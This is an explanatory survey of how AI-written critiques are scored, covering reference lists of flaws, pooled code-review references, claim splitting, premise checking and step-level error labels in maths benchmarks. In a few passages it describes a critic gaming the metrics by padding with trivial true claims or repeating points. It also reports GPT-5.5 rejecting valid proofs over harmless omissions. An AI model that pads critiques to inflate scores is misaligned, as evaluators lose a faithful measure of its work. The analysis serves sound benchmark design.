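The simplest fix is to merge the critiques of several people. In Deng and colleagues' data, all the referees of a paper together covered 9.2 of the 23 categories, 81% more than one referee alone. But merging requires several experts to read each piece of work. Conferences have already done this for their submissions, while a new benchmark would need to recruit experts to do it again.

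Merging referees' comments also collects their mistakes. When referees contradicted each other or an author disputed a comment, Deng and colleagues had language models read the meta-review, in which a senior referee sums up the discussion, and decide who was right. Removing duplicates and the comments judged wrong reduced the set from 134,800 comments to 108,600. PhD students in machine learning then checked this filtering on a sample of 50 papers. They agreed with it in 81% of the conflicts between referees, but in only 67% of those between referees and authors. For rejected papers, agreement on conflicts between referees and authors was 50%. A negative meta-review often doesn't settle the disputed point, so the filter may well have removed sound criticisms or kept unsound ones.

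Because even the merged reviews left gaps, Deng and colleagues scored a machine-written review only in categories where at least one referee had commented. A model therefore no longer loses points for raising a subject the referees ignored, even if its criticism is wrong. The models in this study saw only the text of the papers, yet all of them occasionally commented on figures, though in fewer than one paper in twenty. Such an invented criticism would go unscored if no referee had mentioned the figures. The rule also doesn't help when the referees covered a category incompletely, since a referee who found one flaw in the experiments may have missed three others.

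### Pooling the critics' own findings

Researchers can expand the reference without asking more people to search for flaws. They pool the criticisms from many critics, remove duplicates, have experts judge each one, and add the valid ones. In the worked example, pooling would add the first critic's two extra flaws to the reference and raise that critic's precision to the correct 0.8.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, did this for code review. The original reviewers' comments on 200 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) gave 391 usable criticisms. Six language models, run in two review systems, supplied another 2,145. Eighty software engineers with at least two years' experience checked the pool. At least two of them judged each comment independently, and a core team of six settled disagreements. The final reference contains 1,505 criticisms, of which 1,114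 came from the models. The original reviewers had found only about a quarter of these flaws, and a critic that reported only the rest would have had a precision of 0 against their comments.

The main drawback is the expert time required, much of which is spent on criticisms that turn out to be wrong or redundant. In *AACR-Bench*, nearly half of the models' comments didn't make it into the reference. A pooled reference also favours the critics that contributed to it. Zhang and colleagues then tested five models, all of which had supplied comments to the pool. If a newer model found a flaw that none of the six had noticed, it would still be counted as a false positive, so the pool needs to be expanded whenever a substantially different critic is tested.

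Even the contributing models had low precision when Zhang and colleagues tested them. Without extra context from the code base, GPT-5.2 found 47% of the flaws on the list, but only 7% of its comments matched one. Those figures imply that it wrote roughly 10,000 comments, or about 50 per pull request. Most were probably worthless, but the engineers had checked only 2,145 model-written comments in total, so they can't have seen most of these. True precision may therefore be much higher than 7%. Zhang and colleagues say that a complete list of flaws is not yet achievable.

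### Judging the unmatched criticisms separately

A third approach leaves the reference as it is and asks the grader for a second judgment on every criticism that doesn't match. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, tested code reviewers on 174 pull requests, each with one known defect. A model grader labelled a comment a hit if it identified the defect and a valid suggestion if it was useful in some other way. They reported two numbers: the share of known defects that a reviewer found, and its usefulness rate,

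U = (H + S)/R

where H is the number of hits, S the number of valid suggestions and R the number of all comments. For the critic in the worked example, U would be (2 + 2)/5 = 0.8, which is its true precision.

This only works if the grader can recognise a valid criticism without the reference, which is the problem the reference was meant to solve. Three developers labelled 60 comments from one reviewer, and the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with their majority on 71.7%, though the developers often disagreed among themselves too. Experts can judge the criticisms directly, as 45 scientists did in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), but then every new critic needs another round of expert work.

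Errors by the grader make good and bad critics look more alike. Suppose the grader judges 70% of unmatched criticisms correctly, whether they are valid or not. Of the first critic's three unmatched criticisms, two valid and one false, it will accept 2 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.7 on average, for an estimated precision of 3.7/5, or 0.74. If a worse critic's three unmatched criticisms are all false, the grader will accept 0.9 of them on average, for an estimate of 2.9/5, or 0.58. The true values are 0.8 and 0.4, so the grader's errors shrink the gap between the critics from 0.40 to 0.16.

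Some graders also rate comments as useful more often than others. Pereira and colleagues had three models grade the same comments, and for each of the nine reviewers, GPT-5.4 gave the highest usefulness rate and DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the lowest. Usefulness rates are therefore comparable only when they come from the same grader, though the three models agreed much more closely on which reviewers were stronger.

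The usefulness rate can't replace matching against the reference, because a reviewer can make many valid suggestions about style without finding a serious bug. Google's Gemini Code Assist had a usefulness rate of 78.0% but found only 8.1% of the known defects, while the best reviewers found about a third.

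## Splitting a critique into atomic claims

A criticism can be partly right. Critique C of the average-speed solution correctly objects to step 3 but gives a false reason, so a grader who has to accept or reject it whole will be wrong about part of it. Some researchers therefore split critiques into atomic claims, the smallest statements that a grader can separately judge true or false. *The Critique of Critique*, by Sun and colleagues, describes an early method of this kind called MetaCritique.

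### The three steps of MetaCritique

GPT-4 carried out every step. It first wrote a reference answer to the original question and a reference critique of the answer under review.

Next, GPT-4 split both the critique being evaluated and the reference critique into atomic claims. Its instructions include an example critique of an answer that recommended dusting flour on bread to sweeten it. The critique becomes four claims: the answer violates common sense, because flour isn't sweet; dusting flour on the bread wouldn't sweeten it; the correct answer is to dust powdered sugar; and sugar is sweet.

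In the last step, GPT-4 checked the claims. For precision, it judged whether each claim in the critique was true, given the question, the answer under review and the reference answer. It was instructed to trust the question most and the answer under review least. For recall, it judged whether the critique stated or implied each claim in the reference critique. Precision, recall and F1 are calculated from the counts.

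A sound criticism that the reference critique lacks still counts as true here, so it doesn't lower precision. The claim-level score that Wang and colleagues used in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* does penalize such criticisms, because their prompt divides the number of points shared with the human critiques by the number of points the model made.

To apply MetaCritique to critiques A, B and C, we can count each verdict as a claim and add a verdict to the earlier reference critique. The reference critique then has five claims: the solution is wrong, step 3 is wrong, the mean ignores the longer time on the slow leg, the right answer is 40 km/h, and step 4 carries the error forward.

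| Critique | True claims | False claims | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The solution is wrong; step 3 is wrong; average speed is total distance over total time; the right answer is 40 km/h | None | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| B | The solution is wrong | Step 2 is wrong; the first leg takes half an hour | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| C | The solution is wrong; step 3 is wrong | 30 + 60 is 80 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

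The ranking is sensible, but B's whole score comes from the verdict, and C gets half marks although its only reason is false. A's score also depends on how lenient the grader is. The claim that the mean doesn't account for the longer time on the slow leg isn't explicit in A, but a grader could infer it from A's definition of average speed. If the grader counts it, A's recall rises to 0.8 and its F1 to 0.89.

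True but unimportant claims can do more damage than this. In an example that Sun and colleagues published, Kevin is far more physically versatile than Nick because one of them is an injured athlete in bed, and the question is which one. A model answered Kevin, even though it had explained that Nick was the one in bed. The critic, Vicuna-33B, called the answer correct and complained only that the justification was unclear. GPT-4 split this critique into seven claims and judged five of them true, including that Nick is injured and that the explanation should be more concise. It also judged that the critique covered two of the five reference claims. One of those two, the advice to interpret the question correctly before answering, would fit almost any wrong answer. With precision at 5/7 and recall at 2/5, F1 is 20/39, or 0.51. (The paper prints 10/39, apparently by mistake.) So a critique that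 approved a wrong answer scored about as well as critique C.

### How well GPT-4 checked the claims

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 100 pairs of a question and a flawed answer from 16 public datasets for question answering, reasoning, entailment and summarisation. Each pair had one human-written critique and two model-written ones. Two postgraduates labelled the claims in place of GPT-4, and a third reviewed their labels and settled disagreements. For a human baseline, another postgraduate labelled 100 randomly chosen claims.

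The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4 and of this postgraduate. The last column, calculated from the annotators' labels, gives the accuracy of a grader that always chooses the more common label.

| Check | Critiques | GPT-4 | Postgraduate | Always the more common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claim true? | Human-written | 89.1% | 90% | 87.6% |
| Is the claim true? | Model-written | 88.0% | 86% | 71.9% |
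| Is the reference claim covered? | Human-written | 85.5% | 86% | 51.3% |
| Is the reference claim covered? | Model-written | 86.8% | 85% | 53.3% |

GPT-4 was about as accurate as the postgraduate, although with a sample of 100 claims the margin of error is roughly 6 or 7 points either way. The first row is much less impressive than it looks, because people seldom make false claims in their critiques, so a grader could score well by calling every claim true. If GPT-4 called as many claims true as the annotators did, its kappa on this check was about 0.50 for human-written critiques and 0.70 for model-written ones. Without a reference answer written in advance, its accuracy fell to 81.5% on model-written critiques and 86.4% on human-written ones, where calling every claim true would have been more accurate.

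### What the correlation of 0.886 measures

On model-written critiques, MetaCritique's F1 had a Pearson correlation of 0.886 with the F1 calculated from the annotators' labels. When GPT-4 instead gave each critique a single score from 1 to 7, the correlation was 0.390. On human-written critiques, the correlation was 0.841 for MetaCritique and 0.508 for the single score.

This is weaker evidence for MetaCritique than it seems, because the annotators' standard depended on GPT-4. They labelled claims that GPT-4 had extracted and judged coverage against a reference critique that GPT-4 had written. If the reference critique omits a real flaw, a critic that reports only that flaw gets a recall of 0 from both GPT-4 and the annotators, so they agree on a score that is wrong.

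People gave GPT-4's reference critiques and extracted claims average ratings between 6.5 and 6.8 out of 7. But under the instructions, a reference critique could get the top mark if it identified the most important errors and made very useful suggestions. Raters weren't told to look for flaws that GPT-4 had missed.

The single mark was also at a disadvantage, because it measured something different. GPT-4 had to give 1 to 3 to a critique with a wrong verdict and 4 to 7 to one with a right verdict. The critique of the Kevin answer could therefore get at most 3, while A, B and C would all get at least 4. The standard was an F1 in which the verdict is just one claim among several, so the single mark would have correlated poorly with it even if GPT-4 had followed the instructions perfectly. To find out which score is closer to expert opinion, one would need experts to rate the critiques as wholes.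 (Sun and colleagues did find that the critiques MetaCritique preferred led to better revisions, which is some independent support.)

A version with weaker graders suggests that much of the correlation comes from the shared material. WizardLM-70B checked whether claims were true, and WizardLM-13B checked coverage, presumably using the same references and claims from GPT-4. On model-written critiques, WizardLM-70B was right about 72.3% of the claims, hardly better than calling everything true. Yet the resulting F1 had a correlation of 0.709 with the annotators' F1. The correlation seems to come mostly from coverage, since GPT-4's recall alone had a correlation of 0.831.

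### Why a small model outscored people

When Sun and colleagues used MetaCritique to rank critics, AUTO-J, a 13-billion-parameter model, got an F1 of 71.1 and the human critics got 64.0. The human critics had higher precision (83.2 against 76.4) but lower recall (60.7 against 70.7).

People scored lower than models mainly because they wrote less. A human-written critique in the test set contained 3.31 claims on average, a model-written one 8.10, and a reference critique 7.02. If each claim could cover only one reference claim, the average human critique would cover at most 47% of the average reference. People scored higher than that because one claim can imply several others, but a critic who writes eight claims still has a large advantage. Some of what people left out, such as the advice to interpret the question correctly, was probably not worth writing.

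By the annotators' labels, human-written and model-written critiques had almost the same average F1 (58.24 and 58.20), so the labels also don't support the idea that models are better critics than people. AUTO-J wasn't among the models that wrote these critiques. If the ranking used the same critiques, GPT-4 apparently also overestimated coverage, since it put the recall of the human critiques at 60.7 and the annotators put it at 51.0. A shorter critique may well be more useful to someone who wants one decisive objection, but recall against a long reference doesn't measure that.

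### Where one claim ends and the next begins

Precision also depends on how the grader splits the critique. Excluding its verdict, critique C makes one true claim, that step 3 is wrong, and one false claim about the addition, so its precision is 0.5. If the grader splits the false claim into three (that 30 + 60 is not 90, that it is 80, and that the solver added the speeds wrongly), one claim in four is true and precision falls to 0.25, although the critique hasn't changed.

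A critic can exploit the same weakness by padding. If C also mentions that the trip has two legs, that each is 60 km long and that the solver used four steps, it has four true claims and one false one, so its precision is 0.8. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), which describes a system for finding limitations in scientific papers, points out that repetition can also inflate precision, because two nearly identical criticisms can both match the same reference limitation. It therefore lets each reference limitation match at most one criticism.

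*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) calls the definition of an atomic claim contentious, and settles on an indivisible minimal fact whose truth a reader can assess without the surrounding text. These two requirements can conflict. "It takes half an hour" is smaller than "the first leg takes half an hour", but a reader can't check it without knowing what "it" refers to. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a study of fact-checking, concludes that neither very fine nor very coarse claims are ideal.

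*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) tested several ways of splitting text into claims for FActScore, a measure of how much of a generated text is true. The score changed with the splitting method, and a method that gave higher scores didn't necessarily split the text better. The study recommends discarding any extracted claim that the original text doesn't support. Otherwise, a critic can lose points for a claim it never made.

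*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026), a more recent study of peer review, measured how often referees of the same paper repeat each other. It used a coarser unit, defining a claim as one problem that needs one fix. Under this definition, the number of sentences critique C devotes to the addition doesn't matter. But C becomes a single claim again, so the grader must accept or reject it whole.

Gusev had GPT-6 Luna list the claims in each review, with a quotation for each one. In 218 reviews that people had already split into 1,930 items, 96.7% of the items contained at least part of the model's list, in the form of one or more quotations. The model therefore seldom missed a criticism, but this check doesn't show whether it split the reviews in the same places as people did, because one item may contain several extracted claims. A second call grouped claims that stated the same problem in different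 reviews. Gusev could compare this grouping only with other models, and against the majority of three models, its precision was 83.6% and its recall 78.4%.

All four models then did the whole task on the same sample. Two reviews of the same paper shared 11.1% of the problems they raised according to GPT-6 Luna, and between 10.9% and 14.8% according to the others. With every model, two reviews that a detector had flagged as machine-written overlapped more than two unflagged ones, but the difference ranged from 4.2 to 10.0 points. It therefore seems reasonable to use claim-level scores to compare critics when the same model has split all the critiques, but to trust the absolute figures much less.

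### Splitting only the reference

Padding stops working if the grader splits only the reference. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained models to compare two answers and explain their choice. A second model listed the key points that a good critique of the pair should cover. A third labelled each key point as matched, missing or incorrect, with "incorrect" for a point that the critique mentioned but misstated. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, their score is

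F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

so a misstated point lowers the score more than a missing one. On the five-claim reference from the example, critique A matches three points and misses two, for a score of 6/8, or 0.75. Adding true trivia to A wouldn't change this.

False claims outside the list don't change the score either. Critique B matches the verdict but omits the other four points, so its score is 2/6, or 0.33. It also invents a fault in step 2, but no key point concerns that step, so its precision, m/(m + e), is still 1. The score therefore can't replace a check for made-up claims.

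Li and colleagues used the score as a training reward, but only for critiques that preferred the right answer. The reward seems to have improved the critiques. When a critic based on Gemma3-12B chose the right answer, its critique was unreliable 17.1% of the time with the reward and 25.8% without it. GPT-5.5 judged reliability by comparing the critiques with human ones, and it also evaluated the key points and their labels. The evidence that the labels are right therefore comes from another model, although the first lists of key points were based on human critiques.

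### Weighting claims by importance

Counting claims ignores their importance. Weighting them would correct this, but someone has to choose the weights. Raters for *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* use their own judgment, with instructions to weight a false claim by how much it matters to the critique, not by how much it matters to the position being critiqued.

*Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes MultiCritique, a method in which four models criticise the same answer in units that each describe one flaw. Each unit states where the flaw is, what is wrong, how to fix it, which criterion it violates and how severe it is. GPT-4 then reads all the critiques together and sorts the units into seven categories, using penalties that people assigned to the categories in advance as weights.

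| GPT-4's judgment of the unit | Penalty |
|---|---|
| It is accurate and helpful | 0 |
| The passage has no such flaw | 5 |
| The description of the flaw is wrong | 4 |
| The suggested fix is wrong or causes new errors | 4 |
| It names the wrong criterion | 2 |
| It misjudges the severity | 1 |
| The suggested fix is reasonable but wouldn't help | 1 |

Critique B would get a penalty of 5 for its invented fault, and critique C probably 4 for misdescribing a real one. The penalties add up over the critique, so adding sound remarks can't offset a false one. But there is no penalty for faults the critic misses, and each additional unit can only leave the total unchanged or make it worse. A critique with nine sound criticisms and one invented one gets the same 5 as critique B, and a critique that finds nothing gets a perfect 0.

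Lan and colleagues used the totals to pair better and worse critiques for training, and required the two totals to differ by more than 5 points. Because they didn't fully trust GPT-4's categories, they kept a pair only if the supposedly better critique also led to better revisions. On the 10-point scale of *CriticEval*, reinforcement learning raised the critic's score for feedback from 5.71 to 6.07 with the revision filter, but lowered it to 4.84 without it. GPT-4 also graded these critiques, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the weighted claim labels were evidently too noisy to train on by themselves.

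### When one false premise is enough

Sometimes a single false claim defeats the whole criticism, and averaging scores across its claims would then be misleading. One referee objected that a method's reproducibility was limited because its authors had tested it only on Gopher, a language model that didn't seem to be publicly available, but the paper's appendix reported results with a public model. One could split the objection into three premises: the authors tested only Gopher, Gopher isn't public, and results from a private model are hard to reproduce. Even if the last two are true, the objection fails because the first is false.

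In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) found that human annotators disagreed about criticisms with a false premise, because each silently decided how much the premise mattered. The researchers therefore had a model write out every premise of a criticism, including the unstated ones, and asked annotators to judge each premise separately. They combined the judgments in two ways. One rule accepts a criticism only if all its premises hold. The other takes a weighted average, which reduces the effect of a single mistaken label. Because importance was hard to measure, they weighted each premise by how far it was from trivial, on a scale from 0 to 2.

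Fifteen graduate students spent 244 hours labelling 657 points from reviews of 40 machine-learning papers, along with 1,748 premises. Eight language models' agreement with the students was only 0.3 to 0.4 (kappa), but it was significantly higher when the models judged premises instead of whole criticisms. The students skipped the premises whenever they thought the model had split a criticism unfaithfully, so the result applies only to criticisms that the model had split well.

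Requiring every premise to hold stops padding from affecting the score, but it compounds the grader's mistakes. Suppose a grader recognises a true premise 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It will accept a sound criticism with one premise 90% of the time, but one with six premises only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the time. *DecMetrics* (2025) reports a milder form of this effect in ordinary fact-checking. Performance fell slightly when a statement counted as supported only if all its atomic claims were, which the paper attributes to inessential claims that are hard to verify.

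The largest recent test, *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026), uses this strict rule. It collected 9,267 review comments, already judged by experts, on 217 papers. GPT-5.5 rewrote each comment as one to six premises without seeing the paper. Jev, a much cheaper model that estimates the probability that a statement holds in a text, then scored each premise against the paper. Each comment got the score of its lowest-scoring premise. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a randomly chosen comment with a factual error scored lower than a randomly chosen comment without one. Guessing would give 50.

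| Method | Language processing | Machine learning | Natural sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev judges the whole comment | 49.9 | 61.2 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.5 judges the whole comment | 63.2 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5.5 splits the comment, Jev checks the premises | 63.0 | 68.7 | 67.5 |

Splitting comments into claims made the cheap model much more accurate. It then matched GPT-5.5 reading the whole comment, at about half the cost, but wasn't clearly better. Both still ranked a false comment above a sound one in roughly a third of the pairs.

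## Labels that mark the step where an error occurs

A person or a model has to read a free-text critique to score it, and even GPT-5.5 misjudged many of the review comments in *PremiseCheck*. When the work being critiqued is divided into numbered steps, a program can check part of the critique. Annotators mark the first wrong step in advance, the critic has to name that step, and the program compares the two numbers. The label for the average-speed solution is 3.

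*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical case. A model had to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. It correctly reduced 568° to 208°, but then wrote the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and the label marks that step. Acting as critic, QwQ-32B-Preview tested the identity at 30°, found that cos 150° = −cos 30°, and named the right step, though it would have got the same score for writing only the step number.

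The label records only the first error because the steps after it are hard to judge. For example, step 4 of the average-speed solution uses the incorrect 45 km/h from step 3, but its own reasoning may be sound, so whether to call it wrong is a matter of convention.

### Who made the labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected PRM800K, a dataset of step labels, to train a model that scores each step of a solution. Labellers read model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for steps that were correct but made no progress. They saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because the team didn't want to bias them towards one method. For about 95% of the data, they stopped labelling at the first negative step.

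The team admitted only labellers who agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. It mixed more test questions into the later work and removed labellers whose quality slipped too far. It also discarded labels from test questions and from tasks that a labeller couldn't complete, which left about 800,000 of nearly 1.1 million. The solutions weren't sampled at random, because labellers mostly saw ones that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the team's current model. The team chose these because labels on them would improve the model most.

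*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) uses tasks in which anyone can recognise a mistake, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects that people swap. Its dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, has 2,186 solutions by the model PaLM 2. In one of them, the solver sorts four words and leaves out "hypochlorite". For four of the five tasks, at least three annotators without special expertise labelled each solution, and the majority decided the final label. The annotators hardly ever disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was at least 0.979). A program labelled most of the solutions in the fifth task.

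People found these mistakes easily, but GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, gave the right answer for only 52.9% of the solutions. That result is now out of date. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) repeated the test with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and concluded that they can identify such errors.

Most of Zheng and colleagues' 3,400 solutions were to competition or olympiad problems, so the team recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, who first had to pass an examination. Models divide their solutions into steps very unevenly, so the team had another model redraw the paragraph breaks to make the steps comparable. Three experts then labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and, if necessary, a fifth, until three agreed. The team dropped a solution if no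 three of the five experts agreed, or if its final answer was wrong but the experts had found no error.

About 30% of the solutions were lost this way. The first three experts had all agreed on about two thirds of the rest, which is fewer than half of the original solutions. A good score on *ProcessBench* therefore shows that a critic can find errors on which experts agree, but may overstate how well it finds other errors.

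The labels also show how much checking only the final answer misses. Among solutions with a right final answer, 3.5% contained an error on the grade-school problems and 51.8% did on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sets.

### Accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions

*ProcessBench* measures a critic's accuracy separately on flawed and sound solutions. To be counted correct, the critic must identify the exact step with the error in a flawed solution and report no error in a sound one. The score is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, the same F1 that Kong and colleagues later used for proofs.

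A critic with 60% accuracy on flawed solutions and 90% on sound ones has an F1 of 2 × 0.6 × 0.9/1.5 = 72%, slightly less than the ordinary average of 75%. A critic that passes every solution has accuracies of 0% and 100%, so its average is 50% but its F1 is 0.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 49.4 and an F1 of 2.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, which implies that one of the two averaged accuracies was about 98% and the other about 1%. Weak critics in this study approved almost everything, so Llama must have found the first error in only about 1% of flawed solutions. The same model had an F1 of 58.0 on *ProcessBench*.

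Papers as recent as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still use *ProcessBench* with the same F1 metric. But the benchmark was already fairly easy for the best critics of 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9 across the four sets, while GPT-4o averaged 61.9.

### Olympiad proofs by stronger solvers

Pandit and colleagues wanted errors that were harder to catch, so they had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 olympiad-level problems. Most of the problems require an open-ended answer such as a proof, so a critic can't just check a final number against a memorized one. Annotators, most of whom had graduate education in mathematics, labelled all 1,860 steps of 200 solutions, and each label went through three rounds of review. The annotators marked a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or was insufficiently justified.

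The team tested two ways of finding the first error. In the first, they asked only for the number of the first wrong step. In the second, they asked for a judgment on every step, and a program picked the first one judged wrong. They also used these step judgments to get a verdict on the whole solution. The table shows F1 for both methods and for the whole-solution verdict.

| Critic | First error, asked directly | First error, from judgments of every step | Verdict, from judgments of every step |
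|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 75.7 | 89.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.6 | 64.8 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 62.8 | 85.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 45.2 | 33.6 | 63.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3 | 38.6 | 73.4 |

The last two columns come from the same answers, so the difference between them is due to how well the model located the error. Gemini 2.5 Pro was good at recognising that a solution was wrong, but it often marked the wrong step.

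The choice of prompt changed some scores by ten points or more, and not always in the same direction. Pandit and colleagues suspect that judging every step makes a strong critic look more closely but is too much for a weak one. Tyen and colleagues had found that asking about every step also led critics to raise more false alarms on sound solutions. This would be expected if each judgment carries some risk of a false alarm. At a 5% risk per step, a critic would reject 40% of sound ten-step solutions. Scores on these benchmarks are therefore comparable only when the critics had the same prompt.

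Pandit and colleagues also compare the scores with 50, which they take to be the result of random guessing, but guessing would score much lower at locating errors. The solutions average about nine steps, so a critic that reports no error half the time and otherwise picks a random step would be right on half of the sound solutions and about 5% of the flawed ones. Its F1 would be about 10. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score steps, fell from 78.3 on *ProcessBench* to 37.3 here, which is poor but well above chance.

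### Fatal and recoverable errors

The first error in a proof may be trivial, so in *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong and colleagues had experts keep reading past it. The experts distinguished fatal errors, which break the whole argument, from recoverable errors, such as a slip in notation or a small missing justification, which need only a local repair.

One of the 888 proofs tries to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves that enclose a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions for a vector at right angles to the curve, which is a recoverable error. Step 9 makes a fatal error by concluding that the circle is the minimum because it is the only candidate, without having shown that a minimum exists. A label that recorded only the first error would mark step 5, so a critic that ignored the sign error and identified the fatal one would be marked wrong.

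The experts recorded the first fatal step and the recoverable errors before it, and explained in a written comment what was wrong. They didn't have to list anything after the fatal step, because the proof had already failed there. The grader therefore must not count a criticism of a later step as false just because the experts don't mention it, though it may do so if the text of the proof doesn't support the criticism. This rule doesn't cover steps before the fatal one, so a sound criticism that the experts missed there counts against the critic, as it would with any incomplete reference.

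Since the comment is prose, this benchmark needs a grader again. Kong and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b and told it to treat the experts' annotations as the truth and not to judge the proof itself. A criticism counts as a match only if it names a step that the experts marked, gives essentially the same reason, and has support in the text of the proof. The grader then assigns one of four marks:

| Mark | When the grader gives it |
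|---|---|
| 1 | The proof is sound and the critic accepts it, or the critic finds every relevant error and makes no material false claim |
| 0.75 | The critic finds the first fatal error but misses recoverable ones or adds minor false claims |
| 0.5 | The critic rightly rejects the proof, but its reasons match the experts' poorly |
| 0 | The verdict is wrong |

(If a flawed proof has only recoverable errors, a critic that finds some of them can get 0.75.)

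The 96.7% agreement between this grader and human assessors only partly reflects the grader's ability to compare reasons. When the critic's verdict is wrong, or when the critic accepts a sound proof, the mark follows from the verdict alone. Only correct rejections require the grader to compare reasons. If those made up half of the sample and the grader agreed with the human assessors on all the others, its agreement on correct rejections would be 93.4%, which is still high.

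When critics were graded on their reasons as well as their verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest F1, at 65.1, and GPT-5.5 scored 64.9. On invalid proofs, the eleven critics scored an average of 12.3 points lower under this grading than when only their verdicts counted. Most of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted contained a faulty inference or an incomplete argument, errors that a critic can easily overlook if it checks one line at a time.

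The half marks make the drop hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but scored 55.1 when its reasons were also graded. If that score is the average of the marks, its correct rejections earned about 0.75 each on average. GPT-5.5 could have found the fatal error every time and always missed something smaller, or matched the experts fully in half of the cases and poorly in the other half. The drop therefore doesn't show that a quarter of its correct rejections were for the wrong reasons. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 0.92 per correct rejection, so at most about 15% of its correct rejections can have matched the experts poorly.

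### The right step for the wrong reason

*ProcessBench* would give critique C full marks, because its false reason doesn't count. The three critiques compare as follows, if experts treat step 3 as the fatal error:

| Critique | Verdict only | First wrong step | Kong and colleagues' marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right step, right reason | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: wrong step, false reason | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C: right step, false reason | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

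Kong and colleagues score A and C differently, but they give both B and C half marks for a correct verdict. So we can't tell from their published scores how many critics identified the right step but misdescribed the error.

A critic can even do well on a step benchmark without giving any reasons. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained two versions of a critic on data from the same source. One judged each step as correct or incorrect, and the other also explained each judgment. On *ProcessBench*, the version without explanations got an F1 of 67.5 and the other got 65.7. But when the team used the critics as reward models to train a model to solve mathematics problems, the model trained with the explaining critic reached an average accuracy of 47.4%, against 44.1% with the other critic. The differences are small, but the critic with the higher *ProcessBench* score was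 less useful for training.

Step labels can still reduce the work of checking reasons. A program can first reject every critique that names the wrong step, so a grader has to read only the rest. The program would reject critique B, and the grader would compare only A and C with the expert's explanation.

### Disputes about the first error

Experts who agree about what a proof says can still disagree about where it first goes wrong, often because the proof leaves a gap that the reader could fill. One solution from *Hard2Verify* applied a known theorem and then covered only one of the possible cases. The annotators objected to the missing case, but also wrote that the proof should have stated which estimate it was using. The missing case leaves the argument incomplete, whereas a more lenient mathematician might fill in the estimate without complaint.

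Each benchmark handles such gaps differently. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity. Pandit and colleagues give a step no credit unless the proof properly justifies it. Kong and colleagues can label the gap recoverable. A critic might therefore lose points on one benchmark for accepting a step and on another for objecting to it.

GPT-5.5 was often too strict. In Kong and colleagues' analysis, it rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of them it had treated something harmless, such as a customary omission or unusual notation, as a real error. Their own scoring is also strict. The instructions to annotators say that a recoverable error doesn't necessarily invalidate a proof, but the grading prompt treats any proof with a recoverable error as incorrect. A critic that overlooks one sign error in an otherwise sound proof therefore gets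 0, the same score as a critic that accepts a proof with a fatal error.

An error may also become visible at a later step than the one where it began. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), which covers arithmetic, mathematical derivations and medical reasoning, calls this the central difficulty of finding the first error. Suppose step 2 of the average-speed solution had ended with the remark that the two legs count equally, which is true of their length but not their duration. The solver's wrong conclusion from that remark becomes visible in step 3, so one annotator might mark step 2 and another step 3. If the label came from the first annotator, a critic that found the error but placed it at step 3 could be marked wrong.

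### When the problems outgrow the annotators

Labels also get less reliable as the problems get harder. Among the flawed solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept, the first three experts all agreed on 66.7% of those to grade-school problems but only 47.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems. On correct solutions, agreement fell from 95.9% to 80.1%. The experts said they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves, even though they only had to check a solution. The team then gave them reference solutions, but still warns that some labels may be wrong, especially on olympiad problems, and that the solutions it dropped may have been for the hardest problems.

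Wrong labels limit how high a good critic can score. If a tenth of the labels on flawed solutions named the wrong step and all other labels were right, a perfect critic would score 90% on flawed solutions and 100% on correct ones, for an F1 of about 95. A critic that made the same mistakes as the annotators would score higher.

More time and better help can delay the problem. Pandit and colleagues' annotators had the official solutions, and the project took over 500 hours, or at least two and a half hours per solution. Kong and colleagues showed their annotators language models' assessments of each proof, including predictions of the first wrong step, but told them not to trust these by default and to judge for themselves. Even so, as with the model-written drafts in *CriticEval*, some of the labels may reflect the models' oversights.

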